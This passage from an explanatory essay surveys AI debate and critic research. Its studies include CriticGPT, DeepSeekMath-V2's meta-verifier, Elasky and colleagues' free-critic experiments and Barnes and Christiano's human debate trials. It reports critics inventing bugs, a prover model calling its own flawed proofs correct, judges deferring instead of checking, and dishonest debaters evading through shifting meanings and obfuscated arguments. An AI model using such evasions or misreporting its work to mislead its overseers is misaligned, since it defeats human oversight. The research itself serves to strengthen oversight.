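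The threshold $L/(G+L)$ therefore has to lie between $v$ and $u$, and a developer can't choose a sensible penalty without knowing how often the judge makes each kind of mistake. Even knowing these overall rates isn't enough if the mistakes cluster in particular topics. A judge might uphold only 10% of unsound objections overall but nearly all of those about obscure software libraries. Training would then push the critic toward objections about those libraries, because the payoff rewards predicting the judge's ruling, which matches the truth only where the judge is right.

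Penalties can also leave a critic with little reason to look for errors. If 1 answer in 20 is wrong, a perfect critic with a perfect judge gets an average reward of 0.05 per answer, while a critic that never reads the answers gets 0. Developers can raise the reward for looking by planting errors in the training answers. Because they know what the planted errors are, they can also base part of the reward on whether the critic found them rather than on whether it convinced the judge.

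### Finding faults and inventing them

In experiments, trained critics can be useful, but they also readily make things up. The OpenAI studies of 2022 and 2024 used models that are now very old, so we can learn little about current critics from their error rates, but how those critics went wrong is still instructive.

Saunders and colleagues trained their critic to imitate criticisms that people had written. They asked people to list every flaw they could find in a summary, either alone or after seeing eight of the critic's suggestions. People with the suggestions found about 50% more flaws. On summaries written by the model itself, people working alone found something to criticize in 54% of cases, and those with suggestions did so in 78%. The average rating also fell, from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

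This could mean that the suggestions helped people notice flaws, or that people believed whatever they were told. To separate the two, Saunders and colleagues had some writers produce misleading summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw and record what it was. Readers found the flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with suggestions, so the suggestions did help them notice more. The writers judged 73% of the criticisms valid when readers worked alone and 71% when readers had suggestions. But readers with suggestions wrote more criticisms overall. Valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, and the percentages imply that invalid ones rose from roughly 0.2 to 0.4.

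Saunders and colleagues also asked whether a model can state the flaws it detects. They compared two ways of picking the better of two answers to the same question. The first used the model's own score for whether an answer contained a flaw. The second used the model's written criticisms, after checking which were valid and, for summaries, how severe they were. If the score picks better answers than the criticisms do, the model has some information about quality that its criticisms leave out.

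That happened with summaries and with 3-SAT, a type of logic puzzle. With addition and a reading-comprehension test, the written criticisms did better, though they had a small advantage because the check would discard a wrong guess. On summaries, the gap stayed about the same as models got larger. Part of that gap may not come from flaws the model could have named. Saunders and colleagues suggest, for example, that the model might recognize the style of a careless writer. Whatever the cause, a critic's "I disagree" can be better evidence than the reasons it gives, which is awkward for a judge who wants to take nothing on trust.

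McAleese and colleagues, who trained CriticGPT, found cases of the opposite, where written critiques caught bugs that a classifier missed. They trained separate classifiers to detect tampered code. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still found the planted bug about 54% of the time, so a score can't replace a written objection either.

CriticGPT's training came closer to setting rewards for the critic. Contractors took code written by ChatGPT, planted subtle bugs in it, and described each one. They then ranked several critiques of the tampered code and were told to prefer critiques that were accurate, comprehensive and concise and avoided nitpicks. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict these rankings, and trained CriticGPT to score well with the reward model. A bug the critic made up therefore lowered its reward only if contractors tended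 to notice such inventions, and McAleese and colleagues knew that contractors might struggle to check obscure claims. The planted bugs gave contractors known errors to look for in the critiques. Critics trained without tampered code did much worse.

In one published example, the task was to write a function that opens files only inside a directory called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked that the file's path began with those characters, and CriticGPT correctly pointed out that a user could get around this by giving another directory a similar name. It also complained that the function opened files only for reading, although nobody had asked for anything else. A judge who took both comments equally seriously would think the code was worse than it was.

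McAleese and colleagues could adjust this after training. They generated 28 critiques for each answer and kept the one with the highest total of

$$\text{reward model score}+\lambda\times\text{number of passages criticized}$$

where a larger $\lambda$ favors longer critiques. Depending on the setting, CriticGPT criticized between two and five passages on average. No setting was clearly best, because the right balance between missed and invented bugs depends on what false alarms do to the people who use the critiques, and the experiment that would have answered this was too expensive to run. Without this selection step, CriticGPT was more cautious. It made fewer false claims than ordinary ChatGPT but could also be less thorough on bugs that had occurred naturally.

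Adding a person improved the trade-off. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments mostly kept or deleted them, and less often edited them or added their own. The resulting critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT's and contained fewer invented bugs and nitpicks, although still more than those of people working alone. On code with naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred the teams' critiques to unaided human ones 60% of the time, compared with 63% for CriticGPT's own critiques, so the filtering doesn't seem to have made raters like the critiques more.

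CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT training examples, most of them not code, that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it claimed to have found a problem, a second contractor reviewed the answer with the critique and agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second contractors who reviewed "flawless" answers without a critique gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time, so the critic was finding problems that people had missed. Still, about three quarters of its complaints did not lead to a substantially lower rating, and a judge who believed all of them would have marked down many good answers.

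In another experiment, contractors saw two solutions to a hard programming problem, one of which passed all the tests, and had 20 minutes to say which, without running any code. Critiques made no significant difference to their accuracy. McAleese and colleagues suspect the reason is that they had sampled many solutions to get ones hard enough to judge, but only one critique of each, and the critic couldn't spot the bugs. A critic that can't find the error won't be useful, whatever it is rewarded for.

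### Checking the criticism

Even a reward based on the truth can teach a critic to invent faults if it rewards the wrong thing. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, ran into this while training a model to check mathematical proofs. The critic, which they call a verifier, read a proof, listed its problems and gave it a score $s'$. The possible scores were 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. Human experts had already scored the same proofs, and the reward depended on how close the verifier came to the expert's score $s$:

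$$R_{\text{score}}=1-|s'-s|$$

This rule penalizes a missed flaw and a false alarm of the same size equally, so the verifier does best to mark down any proof that is more likely than not to be flawed. The rule ignores the verifier's list of problems. Suppose a proof divides by zero in line 4 and an expert has given it a 0. A verifier that also gives it a 0 but blames a correct step in line 9 gets the full reward.

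Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, the *meta-verifier*, to check the criticism. Experts rated the verifier's analyses, and the meta-verifier learned from these ratings to judge whether the reported problems existed and whether they justified the score. The new reward was:

$$R_V=R_{\text{format}}\times R_{\text{score}}\times R_{\text{meta}}$$

Here $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the response has the required layout and 0 otherwise, and $R_{\text{meta}}$ is the meta-verifier's rating of the analysis. Because the terms are multiplied, a good score on one can't make up for a zero on another. The verifier that cited line 9 as the error would now get a reward of 0 if the meta-verifier detected the mistake and rated the analysis 0. A verifier that didn't mention line 4 and gave the proof a 1 would also get 0, because $R_{\text{score}}$ would be 0.

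The meta-verifier's average quality score for the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's own scores for the proofs were as accurate as before. So the developers could reduce invented faults without making the verifier worse at recognizing bad proofs. But the verifier had just been trained to raise the meta-verifier's score, so some of the improvement may come from analyses that score higher without being better. New ratings from experts would be a stronger test.

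Li and colleagues call this a debate-like form of training, because one model criticizes a proof and another criticizes the criticism. The method relies on the second task being easier than the first. Checking whether a given line contains an error is less work than searching a whole proof for one. Shao and colleagues found that the second task was easier, and that models also needed fewer examples to learn it.

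Shao and colleagues then used the same check to label new proofs automatically. For each proof, the verifier wrote several independent analyses, and the meta-verifier checked every reported problem several times. If a majority of these checks upheld enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof got that score. If the checks upheld no reported problem, it got a 1. Unclear cases were discarded or sent to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labeling entirely, and they report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgments.

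The model that writes the proofs also has to criticize them. When it was only asked to do this, it tended to call its proof correct even when the verifier could easily find errors. Shao and colleagues changed the reward so that 76% of it depended on the proof and 24% on an honest assessment of it. A model that presents a worthless proof and claims it is perfect gets 0, while one that presents the same proof but accurately explains its flaws can get 0.24. This is still far less than the full reward for a correct proof that the model recognizes as correct, so admitting an error is the best option only when the model can't fix it.

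## Objections that the judge can check

A judge can rarely see how a developer rewarded the critic, but doesn't need to know this if the objection comes with something the judge can test.

In the earlier invented example, the judge ran the critic's counterexample and confirmed a failure for 60% of wrong programs and, because of mistakes in the test, for 2% of correct ones. A confirmed failure therefore cut a program's chance of being correct from 70% to about 7%. The critic's eagerness to object could affect this result only by changing one of the two percentages, and it can't make a correct program fail a valid test. The judge also learns something when no failure is confirmed. This happens for 40% of wrong programs and 98% of correct ones, so it raises the chance that the program is correct from 70% to about 85%.

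Errors in the test can make the critic's motive matter again. Suppose the test wrongly reports a failure on 1 input in 1,000. A critic that tries 20 inputs and submits any that fail will get a false failure for about 2% of correct programs. A critic that tries 1,000 will get one for about 63% of them, so a confirmed failure is then very weak evidence that the program is wrong. If the errors vary randomly between runs, the judge can remove most of them by running the submitted input again. That won't help if the test is always wrong about that input, for example because the test's author misread the task.

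Faulty tests are common enough to matter. Elasky and colleagues had AI models review BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python programming tasks, and the models flagged problems in 646 of them. One task asked for all the dates in a range, including both ends. January 1 to January 10 is ten dates, but only programs that returned nine could pass the test, so a critic could truthfully warn that a correct program would fail. In an earlier experiment with the unrepaired tasks, the recorded rate of false acceptances was 90% with debate and 30% when judges saw only the program. Elasky and colleagues attribute the difference to the faulty tests and ambiguous instructions.

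### What each kind of check can miss

A program can easily check quotations. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, debaters argued about a story that the judges couldn't read. The debaters marked the passages they quoted, and a program searched the story for each one. It labeled a quotation "verified" if it found a direct match and "unverified" if it didn't. The researchers told the judges to trust only verified quotations.

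The quotations mattered more than the arguments around them. GPT-4 Turbo judges were less accurate when debaters could argue but not quote, because it was then easier to lie about the story. They were most accurate when they saw only quotations, so the arguments must have helped the wrong side more than the right one. AI judges still sometimes believed quotations labelled unverified, even though the researchers had told them not to.

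A match proves only that the words are in the text. Suppose a critic attacks an answer about a lease by quoting clause 14, "The tenant may not give notice in the first year." The next sentence reads, "This clause does not apply to furnished flats," and the tenant's flat is furnished, so the objection is wrong even though the quotation is genuine. A search for matching words also can't confirm a claim that nothing in the lease qualifies clause 14. And some answers depend on hints scattered through a text rather than on any single sentence. The researchers analysed debates about the stories that human judges got wrong, and found that the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations in 26% of cases.

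For code, a failing input is stronger evidence, because it shows what the program does, which is what the two sides disagree about. But somebody has to know the correct output, and on a hard problem nobody might. A failing input also won't reveal faults that leave the output unchanged, such as secretly sending a copy of the user's data elsewhere.

Some tasks come with worked examples that a critic can use. In ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, the solver sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. In one puzzle, Claude Opus 4.6 claimed that the output consisted of four copies of the input, two of them mirrored. With no critic present, the judge compared the rows Opus had pointed to and accepted the answer, which had 165 wrong cells. One of the examples contradicted the rule, but the judge never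 tested the rule on it, as a critic could have done. Still, a rule can fit every example and fail on the new grid, and an answerer can fill in the right grid while describing its rule badly.

Critics can point to a faulty step in almost any argument, but this shows only that the argument doesn't establish its conclusion, which may still be true. Elasky and colleagues ran trial debates on math problems. In one, the critic approved a solution with the right final number even though nobody had justified its key step. In another, the critic confirmed the arithmetic and endorsed a wrong final number. The researchers left math out of their main experiment because comparing final numbers can't distinguish sound reasoning from luck.

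The judge also has to recognize that the step is faulty once the critic has pointed it out. Kenton and colleagues examined 12 debates about simple logic puzzles in which the judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had reached the wrong verdict. In 11 of them, the judge itself had made a logical error. The losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw in its opponent's argument, but this did not change the verdict.

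### An experiment with a free critic

Elasky and colleagues tested whether a critic helps when the judge can see everything. The answerer wrote a program or filled in a puzzle grid. A second copy of the same model read the answer, committed to agreeing or disagreeing with it, and gave its reasons. Both then made two rounds of speeches, and a weaker model from the same family judged the answer. In the comparison condition, called open consultancy, the answerer defended its answer without a critic.

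The experiments covered three pairings of answerer and judge on 976 competitive programming problems and two on 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The gap in ability between answerer and judge varied a lot. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% of the puzzles by itself, while its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%. On code, the largest Qwen answerer solved 74% of the problems and its judge solved 65%.

Their measure, macro-F1, is the average of two scores:

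$$F_{\text{right}}=\frac{2\times\text{right answers accepted}}{\text{all right answers}+\text{all accepted answers}}$$

$$F_{\text{wrong}}=\frac{2\times\text{wrong answers rejected}}{\text{all wrong answers}+\text{all rejected answers}}$$

Each score is 1 if the judge makes no mistakes.

For the larger Qwen pairing, about 737 of every 1,000 programs were right and 263 were wrong. After consultancy, the judge accepted about 160 of the wrong programs and rejected 35 of the right ones, for a macro-F1 of 0.69. After debate, it accepted about 87 wrong programs and rejected nearly the same number of right ones (34), for a macro-F1 of 0.83.

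The table gives the results for all five pairings. The last two columns give the share of correct verdicts in which the judge checked something itself. Each range covers the format with and without the speeches.

| Answerer and critic / judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 from debate | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 94–99% | 97–98% |
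| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 78–88% | 91–100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 98–100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points (not significant) | 67–82% | 16–31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (not significant) | 61–67% | 25–53% |

The larger Qwen pairing gained 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions, so Elasky and colleagues put the benefit at 7 to 16 points where they found one. In the last two pairings, the experiment would probably have detected a gain of about 3 points for gpt-oss or 5 points for Qwen, but could easily have missed a smaller one.

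Most of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers. The drop of 7.3 to 10.0 points reported earlier is a share of all verdicts, and it is much larger as a share of wrong answers alone. By the published counts, the share of wrong answers accepted fell from about 61% to 33% for the larger Qwen pairing, from 49% to 22% for Gemini and from 70% to 47% for Opus. A developer using the Opus pairing to reward answers would still have rewarded nearly half of the wrong ones.

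On the puzzles, the answerer's defense was useful too. When Gemini 3 Flash judged from the answer alone, 10.8% of its verdicts were false rejections. Adding the answerer's explanation of its rule reduced this to 0.8% but raised false acceptances from 13.3% to 18.3%. Debate lowered false acceptances to 8.3% and produced no false rejections. Apparently the explanation helped the judge recognize when a rule was right, and the critic gave it reasons to doubt the rule when it was wrong.

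### The critic's advantage

Elasky and colleagues explain the split between the pairings with two conditions. The first is the *critic's advantage*, which means that the critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. They measured this by scoring both the critic's decision to agree or disagree with the answer and the judge's verdict when the judge saw only the answer. In the larger Qwen pairing, the critic's macro-F1 was about 0.86 and the judge's was 0.66. In the smaller Qwen pairing, the critic was less than one point better, and in the gpt-oss pairing it was slightly worse.

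Debate can fail to help even when the critic is better at judging answers than at producing them. All of the models were better at judging, including those in the two pairings where debate didn't help.

Even a good critic can be useless if the judge does as well without it. In the published counts, the gpt-oss critic objected to about 47% of wrong programs and 4% of right ones, which gives its objection a weight of roughly 10. That would help a judge with no idea whether the program worked, but the gpt-oss judge already rejected about 60% of the wrong programs and 5% of the right ones when it saw only the program.

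A critic no better than the judge could still help, as long as it made different mistakes. If their mistakes were independent, an error that each caught half the time would get past both only a quarter of the time. But in all five pairings the critic and judge came from the same model family, so they may well have missed the same bugs. A critic from another family might be useful without being better overall, although the judge might find its arguments harder to follow. The condition that Elasky and colleagues propose may therefore result partly from how they paired the models.

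Replacing a judge with a stronger one tests the first condition more directly. Elasky and colleagues gave the debates from the larger Qwen pairing to a judge the same size as the critic. They also tried both judges with simpler instructions.

| Judge and instructions | Macro-F1, consultancy | Macro-F1, debate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, original | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B, simpler | 0.774 | 0.847 | 7.3 points |
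| Qwen3.5-122B, original | 0.805 | 0.837 | 3.3 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B, simpler | 0.820 | 0.839 | 1.9 points (not significant) |

The scores with debate hardly change. The gain shrinks because the judge gets better without the critic, which is what the first condition predicts.

### Judges who check and judges who summarize

The second condition is that the judge treats the critic's objection as a claim to check. Claude Opus read samples of the judges' explanations and recorded whether each judge had done any work of its own, such as tracing the code, constructing a counterexample or solving the problem independently. Where debate helped, judges did such work in 78–100% of their correct verdicts across all the formats. The gpt-oss judge did it in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. With a critic, it apparently summarized the two opinions instead of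 examining the program.

In one gpt-oss debate, the critic correctly objected that the program gave the wrong answer for an input of 0. The right answer was 1 and the program printed 4, though the critic said it printed 0. The judge could have checked this in a few seconds. Instead, it wrote in a table that the program had a special case that printed 1 for an input of 0, which was false, and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

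A Qwen judge handled a similar objection much better. The task was to build a tree of *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total, or report that none exists. The smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, but the program rejected only totals below *n*. With no critic, the judge traced the sample inputs and one trivial case, and accepted the program. In the debate, the critic argued that the program's lower limit was too low. The judge then worked out the true minimum itself, tried a small tree with an impossible total, and saw that the program would produce a tree with the wrong total.

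Nobody has checked Claude's labels against human ratings, and the rates in the table cover only verdicts that turned out to be correct. The judges may also have succeeded by copying the critic. In the three pairings where debate helped, the judge's macro-F1 came within 3 points of the critic's, and a judge that copied the critic would get the same score as the critic. Such a judge could also write out a check that agreed with the critic every time. The rate at which judges upheld unsound objections would be more informative, since a judge that really checks should reject most of them.

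These judges also had to check code by reading it instead of running it, which makes invented bugs harder to spot. Critics objected to right answers in 0.8–1.7% of the puzzle debates but 3.0–10.7% of the code debates. Elasky and colleagues suggest that a false account of what a program does can look convincing to a judge that isn't running it, while a false rule for a puzzle has to match several examples. One critic traced a correct program, skipped a line that updated a counter, and concluded that the program printed −1, when running it would have shown that it prints 3. After the answerer pointed out the missing line, the critic repeated the same trace.

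### Rebuttals and warnings about bias

Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. In the three pairings where debate helped, judges who saw only the answer and this statement reached the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate in 94–99% of cases. In the smaller Qwen pairing, the later speeches moved 104 verdicts toward acceptance and 28 toward rejection, without making the judge more accurate. For the Opus puzzles, the critic's statement and the verdict cost about $0.76 per puzzle, compared with $1.55 for a full debate. Elasky and colleagues limit their conclusion about the later speeches to single verdicts, since rebuttals may still be useful in training.

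The wording of the judge's instructions also mattered. The researchers originally told the judge to treat the answerer's defense of its own code as potentially biased, to trace an example independently, to demand a concrete failing input before rejecting a program, and to lean toward acceptance when in doubt. Removing these instructions raised the smaller Qwen judge's score by 8 points without a critic but by only 1 point with debate. About half of the original 14-point gain from debate therefore came from instructions that lowered the judge's score without a critic.

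Elasky and colleagues think the original instructions pushed that judge to overrule right answers. In one debate, the answerer and critic agreed that a program was correct, and it was. The judge claimed that the code would overwrite the last item in a list whenever a certain index was −1, although the line above ruled out that case. Telling a judge to be suspicious doesn't guarantee that it will suspect the right things. Because the researchers removed all the instructions together, though, we can't tell how much of the harm came from the warning about bias.

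Simpler instructions don't always help. They lowered the gpt-oss judge's scores, partly because it more often wrote its verdict in a format the software couldn't read. This was also the judge that, under the original instructions, mostly stopped checking when a critic was present, even though those instructions explicitly required independent checking. Some judges may not be capable enough to follow the instructions.

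### How much the experiment can tell us

In the larger Qwen pairing, judges accepted about 95% of right programs in both formats, but they accepted fewer wrong programs in debate than in consultancy. If debate had only made judges less inclined to accept, they would have rejected more right programs too, so that isn't the main explanation for debate's advantage here. The check is needed because consultancy makes judges more inclined to accept, and macro-F1 might therefore favor debate even if debate taught the judge nothing. For example, if half the answers are right and two judges guess at random, one accepting 50% of all answers and the other 90%, their macro-F1 scores are 0.50 and about 0.40.

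The protocol may also not be a true debate, because the researchers told the critic that both sides could win if the answer was right and the critic said so. It resembles asking another grader for an opinion and showing it to the judge. This is reasonable, and probably takes less compute than having two systems argue over every answer, but it reveals little about a critic that is trying to mislead the judge.

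The experiment had only five pairings. In the two where debate failed, the critic had no real advantage and the judge also checked less, so we can't tell which problem caused the failures, or whether a good critic could help a judge that doesn't check. The experiment also included no human judges, who might tire of tracing code much sooner than a model does, or might be more willing to try the one input that the critic mentions.

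### Earlier results when judges could see the evidence

Kenton and colleagues had already found that debate was less useful when nothing was hidden from the judge. They used nine sets of two-answer questions and had Gemini 1.5 Pro argue before judges that were weaker or equally strong. On three sets, only the debaters could read an article containing the answer. On those sets, all but the weakest judge were more accurate after a debate than when they answered without the article or a debate, but giving the judge the article worked better still.

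Debate had mixed results on the five text-only sets where the judge saw everything, which covered subjects such as math, logic and science. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate significantly helped GPT-3.5, made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, and hurt the weakest judge, Gemma 7B. It also hurt Gemini 1.5 Pro when that model judged debates between copies of itself. Debate made no significant difference on questions that included images.

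These results are compatible with the two conditions. A critic that is a copy of the judge should have little advantage, and Gemma 7B may have been too weak to check anything. But Kenton and colleagues assigned both debaters their positions, so we can't compare the critics' own decisions with the judge's. Elasky and colleagues say that their test doesn't apply straightforwardly to debates with assigned positions. The 2024 models were also much weaker than those in the later experiment.

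Kenton and colleagues found that asking judges to reason step by step before giving a verdict either made no significant difference or lowered their accuracy. This fits less easily with the idea that judges should check more. The researchers suspect that the weaker judges followed their own reasoning and ignored better reasoning from the debaters. If so, asking a judge to reason more can make its verdicts less accurate unless it has a check it can carry out.

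### Making objections easier to check

Elasky and colleagues recommend rewarding critics for specific tests rather than for general disagreement. A good critic would supply the smallest counterexample it can, or name the premise that would change the verdict if false. For code, small inputs are better because a judge can trace a program on three numbers much more reliably than on three hundred. The judge should also run the program if it can.

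The judge should also check more than what the answerer presents. In 89–100% of the cases where the judge accepted a wrong answer to a puzzle, it had adopted the answerer's rule and reworked the answerer's examples. Elasky and colleagues suggest asking the judge, before it gives a verdict, to compare the two sides' ways of looking at the problem and name the check that would best distinguish them. They also want to let critics agree with the answerer and let judges conclude that neither side has supported its claims.

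Before using debate to reward answers, they would have developers label a small sample to find out whether the critic is better than the judge alone. The sample can't be too small. If 30 of 100 labeled answers are wrong, a critic that catches 60% of errors on average could easily catch anywhere from 42% to 78% of those 30. Labeling is also hardest in fields such as experimental design, where Elasky and colleagues hope debate will eventually be useful. Developers could plant errors in good answers, as OpenAI did for CriticGPT, but a critic that finds planted errors may still miss the answerer's own.

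## Replies, cross-examination and narrowing the dispute

A judge can check an objection only if it is clear what the answerer claimed. If the answerer can change what the claim means after hearing the objection, the critic can never refute it, however good the objection is. In *Writeup* (2020), Barnes, Christiano and colleagues described how this kept happening in debates between people and which rules they added to stop it.

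Their experiments at OpenAI in late 2019 used people as stand-ins for AI systems. Two people who understood a physics problem argued before a judge who didn't, one honestly defending the right answer and the other defending a worse one. A typical question was whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. At first the debaters took turns writing whatever they liked, up to 350 characters at a time. These debates didn't work reliably, even with very smart and motivated judges who spent about an hour on them.

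The main problem was evasion. In one debate, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same even if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest debater avoided answering by asking what "varying" meant and adding a question of their own. Judges struggled to remember which objections each side had dealt with. Dishonest debaters also did well when they decided how to break the problem down, because they could then make a series of true statements that led to the wrong answer.

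### Narrowing the dispute to one claim

Barnes and colleagues responded with a fixed structure. In each round, both sides write at the same time. Each supports its position with two to four claims, in at most 250 characters, and then objects to the other side's argument. A debater can concede an objection or challenge it. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate. The dishonest debater can still refuse to answer a question, but can no longer prevent the round from focusing on it.

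Researchers call this *recursion*, because each round applies the same procedure to a smaller claim. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. The answerer submits a large change to a codebase, and the critic says that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The answerer traces the function step by step to defend it. The critic picks the step that calls a software library and says that the library doesn't behave as the answerer claims. The answerer cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the company runs a different version. The judge now only has to look up which version the company runs.

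The judge can settle the whole dispute this way because the argument for a false conclusion always has a fault. Either a supporting claim is false, or the claims are all true but don't support the conclusion. A critic who picks the faulty part each round will end at a false claim simple enough for the judge to check. If the answerer is right and has argued honestly, every claim the critic could pick is true, and the critic loses. The procedure is also fast, since an argument with 1,024 steps takes only ten rounds if each round halves the part in dispute.

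The critic has to be able to attack the link between the claims and the conclusion as well as the claims themselves. Suppose an answerer says that clause 5 of a lease requires two months' notice, that clause 6 allows notice by email, and that the tenant can therefore leave whenever they like. If clause 14 forbids giving notice in the first year, the conclusion is wrong, but both claims about the lease are true, so a critic who had to challenge one of them would lose. *Debate update*, a December 2020 follow-up by Barnes and Christiano, describes a rule for such cases. Every round also asks which answer is better given everything both sides have said in that round, and the critic can choose to pursue that question.

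A dishonest debater who got to choose the next topic could keep returning to the same question until the debate ran out of time. Another rule now deducts a small part of a debater's score for choosing the topic, and the debate ends when neither side will accept the deduction.

### Questioning an earlier copy of the answerer

Narrowing the dispute made ambiguity a bigger problem, because a short claim taken out of context can mean several things. In a debate about an iceberg with an air bubble in it, one debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. Displacement does increase if "the iceberg" means only the ice, but then the water needn't spill over. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would make the water spill over, but displacement doesn't increase. The debater used whichever meaning suited the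 part under attack, which is the motte and bailey again. The honest debater had 250 characters to explain this to a judge who had barely understood displacement.

The remedy was *cross-examination*. Software can save a copy of an AI answerer whenever it makes a statement, and the critic can question that copy later. The copy hasn't seen the rest of the debate, so it can't adjust its definitions to suit later arguments. In the iceberg debate, the critic would ask whether "displacement" includes the air. If the copy answers no, the critic attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If it answers yes, the critic attacks the claim that the displacement increased. If it avoids the question, the critic can quote that refusal as soon as the answerer relies on the claim.

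This rule lets the critic show the judge two contradictory quotations from the answerer. Otherwise, the critic can only complain that the answerer keeps changing its story, and the judge may well discount the complaint because the critic's job is to object.

Barnes and colleagues suggest letting the critic ask the same question about ten times and choose which reply to show the judge. An answerer that picks between two meanings at random would then contradict itself at least once in 99.8% of cases. The rule can also hurt an honest answerer that words its replies carelessly, since the critic will show the worst one.

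Their example with prime numbers shows how the rule forces a debater to choose one meaning for an ambiguous word. The dishonest debater claims that there are five primes up to 10 (there are four: 2, 3, 5 and 7), counting three up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". This works only if 5 counts twice. Asked what "between" means, the debater answers that it excludes 5. The second group then contains only one prime, 7, so the claim that it contains two is false. If the debater had included 5, the critic would have attacked the addition instead.

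In theory, cross-examination extends the questions debate can settle from the class PSPACE to NEXP, which includes questions whose proofs may be exponentially long. This assumes that the critic, as a copy of the answerer, knows everything the answerer knows and can predict its replies. The assumption may fail in practice if each copy spends its effort on its own side of the case.

Human debaters can't be copied, so the researchers tried to imitate the rule. In one version, a debater who is surprised by an opponent's reply can return to the disputed statement and replay the debate from there, which only works if both sides play in good faith. In another version, which they hadn't tested, each debater has a partner who leaves the room. The opponent's partner returns, reads the debate up to the disputed statement and explains what it meant. The challenger's partner then sees this explanation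 alongside the opponent's and guesses which came from the partner who had been outside. A correct guess wins the debate for the challenger's team. As described, a blind guess would succeed half the time, so a team that expected to lose could improve its chances by challenging for no reason.

Debaters can also disagree about what the original question means. Barnes and Christiano let them ask a "question-definer", who knows about as much physics as the judge. The question-definer sees neither the debate nor the correct answer, so can't tailor the definition to help whoever is losing.

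Barnes and colleagues wanted to improve their rules as quickly as possible, so they mostly tried them on themselves and fixed whatever went wrong. They thought cross-examination helped in several debates, but this kind of testing can't show how much each rule contributes. It also can't show how the rules would work with AI systems, which might find evasions that people don't. (In the later experiment by Elasky and colleagues, rebuttals added little to the critic's opening statement, but that experiment used neither cross-examination nor recursion.)

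### Errors that nobody can find

Recursion also requires the critic to know which part of the argument to challenge. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could often make arguments that both sides knew were wrong, although neither could find the error. They called these *obfuscated arguments*.

Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. Suppose the answerer claims it is prime. The critic can run a quick test showing that it isn't, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows an efficient way to find them on an ordinary computer. The answerer splits the possible factors into two ranges and claims that neither contains one. The critic knows that at least one of these claims is false but has to guess which. After 20 rounds of halving, at most two of about a million possible pieces contain a factor, so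 a guessing critic will almost certainly end up disputing a true claim.

A formal version shows how to do this with any false claim F. The answerer picks a statement A that has a 50% chance of being true and makes two claims:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these claims is false. It is the second if A is true, because F is false, and the first if A is false. Someone who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which claim to attack. The answerer can then use new statements to split each claim in the same way, giving four claims of which exactly one is false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and still only one of them is false.

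Barnes and Christiano didn't expect the RSA-2048 example to cause real trouble, because the critic could explain to the judge that finding factors is much harder than checking the proof behind the quick test. They worried more about physics, because they believed they could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had been studying and saw no easy way to tell these from honest ones. A reader asked whether other experts could find the flaws, and was told that nobody had tested this systematically. The physics examples therefore show that the researchers were stuck, but not that a fresh expert or a current AI system would be.

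Honest arguments are often long too. Barnes and Christiano wrote out two for comparison, and each already had about 30 claims when less than half of the argument had been expanded. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of an individual claim to side with the honest debater on it, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

A critic should not be able to win by saying, "I know there is an error somewhere, but I can't find it," even when this is true, as it would be in the RSA-2048 example. A dishonest critic could say the same about any long and correct proof, and the judge would see much the same thing either way. If this objection could win a debate, a critic trained to win would raise it against every long argument, so its weight would be 1.

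Spot checks don't help much either. If a judge checks 100 of the 1,024 claims at random, an honest argument always passes, but an argument with one false claim also passes 90% of the time, so passing is very weak evidence that the argument is sound. The judge would have to check about 922 claims to have a 90% chance of finding the false one.

The earlier theory avoided this problem by assuming that debaters have unlimited computing power and would therefore factor the number. Irving and colleagues relied on that assumption to show that debate can settle any question in PSPACE. Barnes and Christiano concluded that with realistic debaters, we can essentially trust only arguments that are short enough for the debaters to check in full, or robust enough to fail only if they contain many errors. They considered this a serious limitation. An expert can be justifiably 90% confident in an answer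 from long experience, yet be unable to write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step.

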